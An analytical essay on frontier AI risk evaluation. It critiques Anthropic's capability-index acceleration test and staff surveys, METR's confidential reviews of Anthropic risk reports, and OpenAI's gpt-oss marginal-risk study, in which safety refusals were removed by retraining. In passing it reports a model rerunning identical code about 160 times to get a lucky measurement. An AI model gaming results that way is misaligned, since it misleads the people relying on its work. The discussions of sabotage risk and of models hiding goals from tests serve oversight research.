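| Breakpoint | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
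| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier rate hardly changes, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the later line. With the break at Opus 4.6, that line depends on the scores and dates of two models released about two months apart. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February and published the system card on 7 April. The choice between these dates, six weeks apart, could greatly change the slope over a two-month window.

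The 4.28 ratio deserves little weight for these reasons, but the other two ratios cover longer windows and are still close to 2. Anthropic's own measure had not ruled out a doubling.

A bend in such a trend is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Ho and colleagues tested a similar detector on simulated data. It selected the breakpoint automatically and raised a flag when the ratio exceeded a set threshold. When the simulated progress was steady, the detector still raised a flag 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the detector caught every real acceleration, a flag would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. A reader who started at even odds should therefore end up no more than about 72% sure that progress had accelerated. The researchers recommend using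 the detector, alongside other evidence, to decide what to investigate.

Anthropic's test uses fixed breakpoints and one company's models, so the 38% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to it, and Anthropic doesn't report a rate of its own. Measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. In the real public data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward. A developer that compares its latest models with those from before the break will find more acceleration than one whose baseline starts in 2024.

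### Checks inside the basket

Anthropic ran several checks on its result. In ablation experiments, it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculated the slope ratio. It also ran a walk-forward test, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. If every new model looked like a break in the trend when it was released, a break at Mythos Preview would not be unusual. The test is sensible and addresses the false alarms that Ho and colleagues found, but Anthropic doesn't report its results.

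Anthropic also doesn't give the slope ratios from the ablations. It says in its description of the method that it ran them to confirm the ratio's "relative stability", but in its conclusion it says the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both could be true if the line bent upwards in every version but by very different amounts. A short table of the ablation results would show whether it did, and could label the benchmark families by subject without revealing any tasks.

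Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reporting the range that held the middle 95% of the scores. This range shows how much a score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included. Because every sample came from the set Anthropic chose, the error bars can't show how benchmarks outside that set would affect the score.

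If 70 of the 100 benchmarks in a basket are about coding, a random sample of 80 will include about 56 coding benchmarks. Coding will make up between 65% and 75% of the sample in roughly 95% of draws, and never less than 62.5%, since there are only 30 other benchmarks to draw. If a more representative basket would be half coding, all 100 refits will give coding too much weight, and the error bars may be narrow around a score that is too high. Ho and colleagues' own check has the same limit. They refitted their index on 100 random selections of benchmarks and got growth rates mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, but every selection came from the same 38 benchmarks.

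Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or de-emphasise Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the "natural" set of benchmarks that its staff regularly track, and concedes that this has a selection effect too. A company tends to track what it is trying to improve, so its models' scores may rise faster on its own set of benchmarks than on one chosen by someone else.

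Ho and colleagues looked for an effect like this in public data. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with estimates from benchmarks they had not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were slightly higher, by 0.12 units, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. This is mildly reassuring about the industry's public benchmarks, but it isn't evidence about Anthropic's internal ones. Anthropic could run a comparable check by calculating the slope ratio separately on public and internal benchmarks and publishing both results.

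A biased choice of benchmarks could push the ratio in either direction, because a safety argument looks better if the model is on trend, while a leap in capability impresses customers and investors more. Anthropic published a result that was awkward for its safety conclusion. This is some evidence that it didn't pick the benchmarks to support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that they are representative.

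### Anthropic's four reasons

Since the index showed a bend, Anthropic had to argue that AI hadn't caused it, or at least hadn't caused a doubling. It gives what it calls four independent reasons.

Anthropic first says it can confidently trace the gains it has identified to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews with Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail, and the next section covers METR's work with such confidential material.

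Even a reader who accepts the secrecy and trusts the interviews would want to know how much of the jump these advances explain. If they explain nearly all of it, AI can have caused little, but if they explain half, the argument doesn't account for the rest. Anthropic could publish a rough estimate of the share without describing the research. Interviews are also limited evidence about causes, because researchers may find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and people who made a breakthrough have some reason to remember it as their own. Comparing their accounts with dated experiment logs would provide stronger evidence.

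Anthropic also argues that the index measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so a bend caused by AI would implicate those models. The chronology is right but not very reassuring, because if weaker models had already doubled the pace of research, Mythos Preview could presumably do at least as much, and the company would have found out too late. The argument instead points to a limit of AECI, which can't show how a new model will affect research until that research has produced the next model.

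The next reason concerns productivity. In a staff survey, technical employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic says that progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. Using its best estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output, it calculates that overall progress has sped up by a factor of less than 2. It says a factor of 2 would require productivity gains roughly ten times larger.

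Anthropic doesn't state the elasticity, which describes how strongly progress responds to research output. In a simple model, multiplying productivity by u multiplies the pace of progress by u^e, where e is the elasticity. If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the pace, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by only about 1.3. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends on the elasticity, and although Anthropic may have good grounds for a low figure, it doesn't give them.

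*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes the other input, the employee productivity survey. It finds it unclear what employees meant by productivity and how far Anthropic itself endorses their estimate. On a literal reading, the company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them. The rest of the title says that if this were true, the author would "radically shorten my timelines", meaning expect very powerful AI much sooner. If the survey overstates the gain, Anthropic's conclusion is safer, but the survey is no longer a useful measurement.

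Anthropic's last reason is that its staff overestimated Mythos Preview's early research contributions. In the first weeks of internal use, they claimed several times that the model had made a major contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

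This is useful evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview was already an independent scientist. It tells us less about the threshold, which concerns the pace of research, not who had the idea. A model that reliably carries out other people's ideas could speed up a laboratory a great deal. Anthropic also admits that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. Its follow-up could correct exaggerated claims but couldn't find contributions that nobody had reported.

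The four reasons aren't as independent as Anthropic says. Three depend largely on what its own staff remember or estimate, and Anthropic collected and interpreted those accounts itself. The fourth, about looking backward, is an argument about what the index can measure. Anthropic says it based its decision mainly on its daily use of the model, rather than on these four reasons. In that use, Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement from conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic illustrated it with examples of the model's failures, including a session in which the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

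### What outsiders found

Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release and later built its own index for cybersecurity. The index, presented in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on this index.

Anthropic's general index shows a similar lead. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model Anthropic released days after announcing Mythos Preview, puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models. That line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so the lead equals about five months of progress. Both results support the conclusion that the jump was real. They can't confirm its size, because Epoch's basket covers the field in which Mythos Preview was most impressive,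 and one would expect a bigger lead there than across all subjects.

Opus 4.7 landed about one point above the same line. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had beaten the trend because it was a larger model. He also suspected that Anthropic had evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than usual, which would make the jump look steeper or shallower depending on which date Anthropic used. If size explains most of the jump, then Anthropic was right that AI hadn't caused it, but the interviews about human research gave an incomplete account of what had. Opus 4.7 doesn't prove that size was the cause, though, because one would expect a result that close to the line whether Mythos Preview came from a one-off change in scale or from a research advance that Anthropic hadn't applied to its smaller models.

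It is also weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because the two models came out too close together for one to have helped much with the other.

### How Anthropic used the index afterwards

Anthropic kept using AECI in its later safety assessments, but the index's role changed. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The slope calculation includes only models that set a new high, so neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 could change the ratio.

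Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, did set a new high. Anthropic placed it above the old trend line, "with a similarly-sized jump" to that of Mythos Preview, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. This could mean two things. If Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, then progress since April had returned to its old pace and the earlier leap looks like a one-off. If it had jumped by the same amount again from Mythos Preview, progress was still well above the old pace. Anthropic describes the new model as only "modestly above" Mythos Preview, which favours the first reading. At the old rate, two months of progress would add a little over two points.

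Anthropic treated this result as evidence against the kind of acceleration that its threshold concerns. In April it had explained that the slope up to a model reflects the help of earlier models. By the same reasoning, the score of Mythos 5 can be evidence of how much Mythos Preview and its predecessors contributed, but not of how much Mythos 5 will contribute. Anthropic also cited unpublished internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research.

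In its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the model an AECI score of 162.1, the highest it had measured, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5. The 95% ranges were 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, so the company reasonably called the two indistinguishable. But the Opus 5 score was based on 40 benchmarks and the Mythos 5 score on 67. The method can handle missing results, though they widen the error bars. Readers still can't tell whether Opus 5 would have done especially well or badly on the missing benchmarks.

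Anthropic also left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio as a "non-frontier" model, even though it had the highest score. In April the company had said that it ignored models that didn't advance the frontier, but it didn't explain how large a lead a model needed to count. The exclusion probably didn't favour Anthropic, because Opus 5 scored less than a point above a model released about six weeks earlier, and including it would most likely have lowered the later slope and made acceleration look milder. Readers still need to know the rule in advance, because the same discretion could hide acceleration next time.

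Comparing scores across system cards doesn't solve this, because Anthropic refits the whole index each time it adds models and benchmarks, so a model's score can change from one card to the next. Anthropic says these shifts are well within its error bars, but the range for Opus 5 spans 9.3 points, about eight months of progress at the old rate. A shift well within that range could still matter to a ratio calculated over two months. To track the trend, a reader would need every earlier model's score from the latest fit.

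Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states the conclusion more briefly. Its summary says that the model's ability to speed up Anthropic's research is "in line with current trends" and that METR's tests were consistent with this. In the same summary, Anthropic raises its rating of a different risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from very low to low. It attributes this change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the capability trend, and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report.

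The baseline for "current trends" changes over time. If progress doubled from 14 points a year to 28 and stayed there, each new model would be in line with the current trend. A slope ratio measured against the recent past would fall back to 1, but it would still be 2 when measured against the years before the change. Anthropic's chart for Opus 5 kept the line fitted to the models before Mythos Preview, so readers can compare newer models with the earlier trend. Judging whether the threshold has been crossed requires that line and an explanation of what caused any departure from it.

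## Reviewing with confidential access: METR on Anthropic's risk reports

Readers of the Mythos Preview system card couldn't check the internal benchmarks or staff interviews, but outside reviewers can sometimes see such material. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed three Anthropic risk reports since August 2025 with access to unpublished documents. None of the reviews covers Mythos Preview, but the latest, from May 2026, concerns the same threat of automated research in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

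### How METR carries out a review

Anthropic gives a small team at METR a report and some supporting documents, and the team questions Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The first of the three reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which the documents included the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests and a critique by another Anthropic team. METR also listed assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

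According to METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its projects, METR takes no payment for this work. But companies including Anthropic give it access to models and free usage, which it also needs for much of its other research.

METR rates the major claims in a report in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: whether the report explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that Anthropic could easily fill.
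- Analytical rigour: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the report is realistic about the strength of its evidence.
- Agreement: whether METR believes the claim, on the evidence in the report or from other sources.

METR can therefore agree with a claim that scores poorly on rigour. None of the ratings directly covers whether Anthropic was selective with its evidence, but METR still encountered that problem.

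In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "critical" is the harshest rating for rigour or information, and it applies only to a fault severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. An argument could therefore fail completely without being rated critical, because METR believed its conclusion for some other reason. METR hasn't rated any claim critical in the three reviews, but that isn't praise for Anthropic's arguments.

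In 2026, METR began publishing its reviews in pairs. One review covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it, and the other accounts for revisions Anthropic made or planned in response. METR (2026) recommends the first kind to readers. If METR published only the second kind, readers wouldn't know which faults Anthropic had fixed only after an outsider raised them. In October 2025, METR published only one version and noted in a footnote that an earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The 2026 pairs list each issue that METR removed.

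### What the February 2026 report relied on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. METR's May review deals with the section on automated research and development. Anthropic fears that AI could take over so much technical work that a field such as weapons development, or AI itself, advances fast enough to upset the balance of power. The report rates the risk from Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, as "very low".

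In this inability argument, Anthropic claims that Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and so is far from automating AI research. Anthropic treats AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields because it understands AI research best. METR thinks the proxy is probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several sciences. Without such an argument, reviewers can't rule out that a model that falls short as an AI researcher could still automate some dangerous part of another field.

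Anthropic was running out of tests that Opus 4.6 could fail. The model solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard software problems and came close to the maximum score on one internal set of research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit its designer had chosen for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so by that standard the test could no longer rule it out. Anthropic also estimated that its models were improving at a steady rate, but it had low confidence in this estimate, and its capability index was not yet part of the published case.

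That left a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff, which became the main evidence that the model lacked the ability.

### The survey of 16 staff

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act on its answers). Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

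The lowest answer the survey's 16 participants could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result whether they all put the chance at 40% or at 1%, and only 1% is anywhere near "very low". METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

The participants also did not all agree at first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) points to the system card for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic disclosed that three of the 16 had first said a replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to these five and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

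Some of them may well have misread the question. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, which can only lower the count of such answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 16 people really think a model meets a threshold. Two of them misread the question and answer no, while 3 of the other 12 misread it and answer yes, so the first count is 5. If the company rechecks only the people who said yes, three correct themselves and the count falls to 2, whereas rechecking everyone gives the right count of 4. Anthropic's later checks on what Mythos Preview had contributed to research had the same weakness.

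METR also raised the possibility of social pressure. Someone who has said that a model is dangerously capable may find it harder to repeat this in a direct conversation about their answer than on a form. METR classified the follow-up as a minor issue, partly because it saw no reason in Anthropic's account of the conversations to suspect strong pressure.

One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that the summary "miscounts one missing response to a question as a negative response", and proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 had, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

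One yes among 16 people matters more when a survey is meant to rule something out. If the 16 had been a random sample from a large staff and none had answered yes, the share of the whole staff who would answer yes could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With one yes, the limit rises to 26%. These limits apply to the share of staff who would say yes, not the chance that the model can do the job, and the sample wasn't random, since Anthropic had deliberately mixed people from different roles. METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. It was more worried that staff might be poor judges of the question, and cited its own randomised trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity. It especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used would improve with better scaffolding.

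### Faults in public view and faults that needed access

Any careful reader could have made much of this criticism without confidential access. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who complained that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first and that there was clear potential for groupthink and professional pressure. The system card included the five original answers but the risk report left them out, so a reader had to compare the two documents to notice the omission.

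The table sets out where the evidence of each fault lay.

| Fault | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part | Risk report |
| A "no" could mean any chance up to 50% | Risk report, from its wording of the question; the questionnaire confirmed it |
| Five people first gave a different answer | System card |
| The argument dealt mainly with full automation | Risk report |
| The survey's wording encouraged low answers | Questionnaire, which METR saw in confidence |
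| The report left out the word "modest" | Questionnaire |
| One participant never directly answered | Anthropic's correspondence with METR |

The questionnaire was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. At the start of the form, Anthropic told staff that their answers were a main input on whether the model had reached that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to Anthropic stating the survey's purpose, but thought the title, the opening and the table label could all nudge staff towards the answer that kept the model below ASL-4.

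Staff had judged what Opus 4.6 could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding. Anthropic's report left out the word "modest", which made the result look a little stronger. Someone who doubts that a model could replace a researcher after small improvements may think it could after large ones.

Anyone could have found the two most damaging faults, the 50% option and the focus on full automation, without confidential access. Such access mattered most for checking the figures. The public documents did not contradict the statement that none of the 16 people thought the model met the threshold, and only someone who knew what happened in the follow-up could tell that the statement was false.

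Even METR missed this at first. When it finished the sabotage review in early March, it had read an unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR objected in the review that "0 of 16" overstated the result, but also wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only in its next review, when Anthropic sent the questionnaire and details of the follow-up. A reviewer with confidential access can still repeat a company's mistake if that access doesn't include the relevant record.

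### Agreeing with the conclusion anyway

If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it says, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Its ratings in the updated review show how it came to agree:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
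| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepts the claim about the model and the claim about the risk, but it isn't sure that the first is enough to establish the second. It based its own view largely on other evidence. It had measured the length of the software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, in terms of the time a human would need, and it had early results from a coding benchmark called MirrorCode. By May, the public had also been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science.

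Anthropic also gave METR confidential evidence that was missing from its published argument, including an analysis of how staff used the model, results from its capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence meaningful, but still needed the outside evidence before it would call the risk very low. Readers can't check how much the confidential evidence contributed to that conclusion. They can assess the outside evidence more easily, because METR publishes its task measurements and anyone can look for reports of automated science.

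The months without such a report are evidence that the model can't automate a dangerous field, but how strong depends on who would have spoken up if it could. To use invented figures, suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that it can. If a capable model would have an 80% chance of producing a credible public report within three months, and an incapable model would produce none, three months without one lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. But an AI company that had automated its own research might keep quiet about it. If the chance of a public report were only 30%, the estimate would fall only to about 7%. METR's own tests don't depend on anyone speaking up, and I'd expect them to matter more for AI research than for other sciences, where METR says it lacks expertise.

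The uneventful months of public use after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February support the conclusion METR reached in May. They can't justify the decision to release the model, because no developer can have such evidence for a new model on the day of its release. METR acknowledges that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it. It could therefore have rated the same report more harshly in February.

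METR is uncertain about the middle claim because AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic's threshold also covers dramatic acceleration, but its February report had little evidence on this beyond the tentative estimate of steady progress and the staff's guesses about their own productivity. This gap in the argument became more important in August, when, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

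### The next survey, without a follow-up

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance of getting one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't hold one. METR had sent Anthropic a list of its objections on 25 March, about two weeks before the card came out, and this may have contributed to Anthropic's decision not to hold the conversation.

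The first answers were five of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. The apparent jump in the headline results, from none of 16 to five of 18, comes from the follow-up. The comparison of first answers is rough, since the samples were small and the wording may have differed, but it is a reason to worry about relying on these surveys. Mythos Preview was much stronger on Anthropic's other measures, so if staff gave about the same answers for both models, the survey may not be sensitive enough to register a large gain in ability.

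Publishing the unrevised answers was an improvement, because readers could see the disagreement and judge it themselves. Anthropic's interpretation was weaker. It called the results "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Zvi objected that this was the wrong test. A commenter clarified his point, saying Anthropic should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being a replacement, which they weren't. Five doubters among 18 are consistent with either possibility, so the survey can't rule out either. This time, though, Anthropic didn't base its decision mainly on the survey.

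### What METR made of the redactions

In its two reviews of sabotage risk (the danger that a model with harmful goals might tamper with its developer's work), METR also checked whether Anthropic had good reasons for withholding passages from the public. METR could compare the redacted text with the original. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were true, whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

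In October 2025, METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered details of how Anthropic filtered its data, trained its models and conducted its research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic had removed nothing else from the text.

Two of the withheld details mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Claude Opus 4, compared with an earlier model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The other was how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1, which METR needed to know to judge whether the same safety argument covered both. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the details, but asked it to tell readers what kind of information it had shared, and Anthropic did. METR couldn't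 directly verify the computing estimates, so readers who relied on its assessment also had to trust Anthropic on this point.

The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property, and METR accepted this, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive material and no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought the label should also have included operational security. METR judged that disclosing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and taught the public little about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

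In March, METR found two weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments, both in passages anyone could read, so the redactions didn't cause them. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. It also considered the evidence on the upper limit of what the model could do by itself very limited, because it again came mainly from the survey of 16 staff. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. In October, it had only mostly agreed with two of the three main claims: that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

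Information that was never in the report affected METR's criticisms more than the redacted passages did. In several places METR marks an objection as resolved by private correspondence. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with safety research, and it dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Readers learn that an explanation exists but not what it is, so METR ended up judging a stronger case than the one the public can read.

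Anthropic privately told METR that one of its own published experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

### What METR couldn't check

The automated research section contained no redactions for METR to review, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including the internal research tests, progress monitoring and the survey. METR says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A redaction review covers only what a company wrote and then removed, so a company can pass one by never including awkward material in its report.

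It's hard to see what withholding the survey questionnaire protected. METR's review quotes its title, its opening statement, an answer option and a table label, and Anthropic redacted nothing when it checked the review before publication. The company evidently saw no harm in making those lines public, and could probably have published the whole questionnaire in February.

Anthropic also gave METR summaries of its conversations with the five staff, not the messages. It may have wanted to protect the staff, who would be easy to identify in such a small group. But a summary is a poor way to check for pressure, because its writer may not notice a leading question. Anthropic could have let METR read the messages with the names removed, or speak to the five directly.

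METR had tried something like this in its first review. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, to see whether their accounts matched. It managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR learned more from its written questions. Anthropic had first said that it put negligible training pressure on the reasoning Opus 4 writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, and it was discovered because Anthropic was willing to look again.

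METR acknowledged that it depended on this willingness. In a thread about the October review, it said it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR expected verification to become more important over time.

Anthropic read each review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR considered this reasonable for the October review because the material was sensitive, and said the process had not altered its conclusions or tone. For the two 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. It said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future publication checks to cover only redactions. Anthropic's checks led to one change in those two reviews. In March, METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from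 its predecessor.

A company's veto over reviews creates the same problem as selective reporting of benchmarks. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, but if a company would block a hostile review, readers would see only the agreements. There is some evidence against this in Anthropic's case, since it let METR say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. It also let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, a criticism a company might want to block. But neither fact shows what Anthropic would have done if METR had called the risk high.

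METR has since tried an arrangement that gives companies less control. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished evidence, and METR wrote the risk assessment itself. The companies could decide which confidential facts METR disclosed, but METR (2026) says they "had no editorial control". METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about the redactions, but they no longer have to wonder whether a company could have suppressed the whole report.

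Anthropic's risk reports don't automatically get this kind of scrutiny. When the next one came out in August 2026, Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not requested one.

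## Choosing the models to compare with: OpenAI's gpt-oss risk study

Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 depended on what the model couldn't do. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it added another kind of argument, that even if misused, the new models would add little to what people could already download. Anyone can download, run and retrain these open-weight models, so OpenAI can't withdraw them or add safeguards afterwards. How much they add depends on the models chosen for comparison, and OpenAI's list of those models changed during the study.

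### Absolute and marginal risk

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as the difference from a baseline. They think measuring marginal risk is usually sensible, partly because it is easier. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability reliably, but evaluators can give two models the same test and compare the results.

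A model's marginal risk is the risk of some harm with the model minus the risk without it. "Without it" could mean a world with only internet search, or one with every other model on the market. Since developers can't measure these risks directly, they usually compare the new model's test score with the highest score among the comparators.

Suppose a new model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and three existing models score 58, 50 and 45. The developer accepts an increase of up to 5 points over the best model in its comparison. The new model passes if all three are included, because the increase is 2 points. If the developer leaves out the model that scored 58, the increase is 10 points and the new model fails. There could be an innocent reason to leave it out, such as its being released after the developer chose the comparison models, so readers need to know when the developer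 chose them as well as which ones it chose.

Elicitation can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the new model scores 60 with web access, and the best comparator scores 58 with it but only 52 without it. A developer that tests the comparator without web access will measure an increase of 8 points and fail a model that really adds 2. In a safety argument, that error is on the cautious side. Weak elicitation of the new model has the opposite effect. If it lowers the new model's score from 60 to 54 and the best comparator scores 50, the measured increase is 4 points instead of 10, and the model passes.

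Adding a comparison model can never make the increase larger, because only the highest score counts. A developer that wants to report a small increase therefore has a reason to include many comparison models and test them well. The scores also have random error. If each has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the difference between scores of 60 and 58 runs from about −3.5 to 7.5, so the test can't show whether the increase is within the allowance.

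Test scores also leave out much of what determines marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models and found that existing research was insufficient to establish that risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, analyse how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Test scores contribute mainly to the fourth step, the evidence of added risk.

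### OpenAI's two comparisons

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated a skilled attacker with a large computing budget. The researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They asked whether it would then reach "High" capability, the level in OpenAI's safety policy at which, for example, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also asked whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities.

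To judge whether gpt-oss reached High, OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model of its own that it had already placed below that level. This was a reasonable choice. OpenAI was treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a score below that model's would have proved nothing. For the comparison with other open-weight models, it used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The biology results for the retrained gpt-oss were:

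| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
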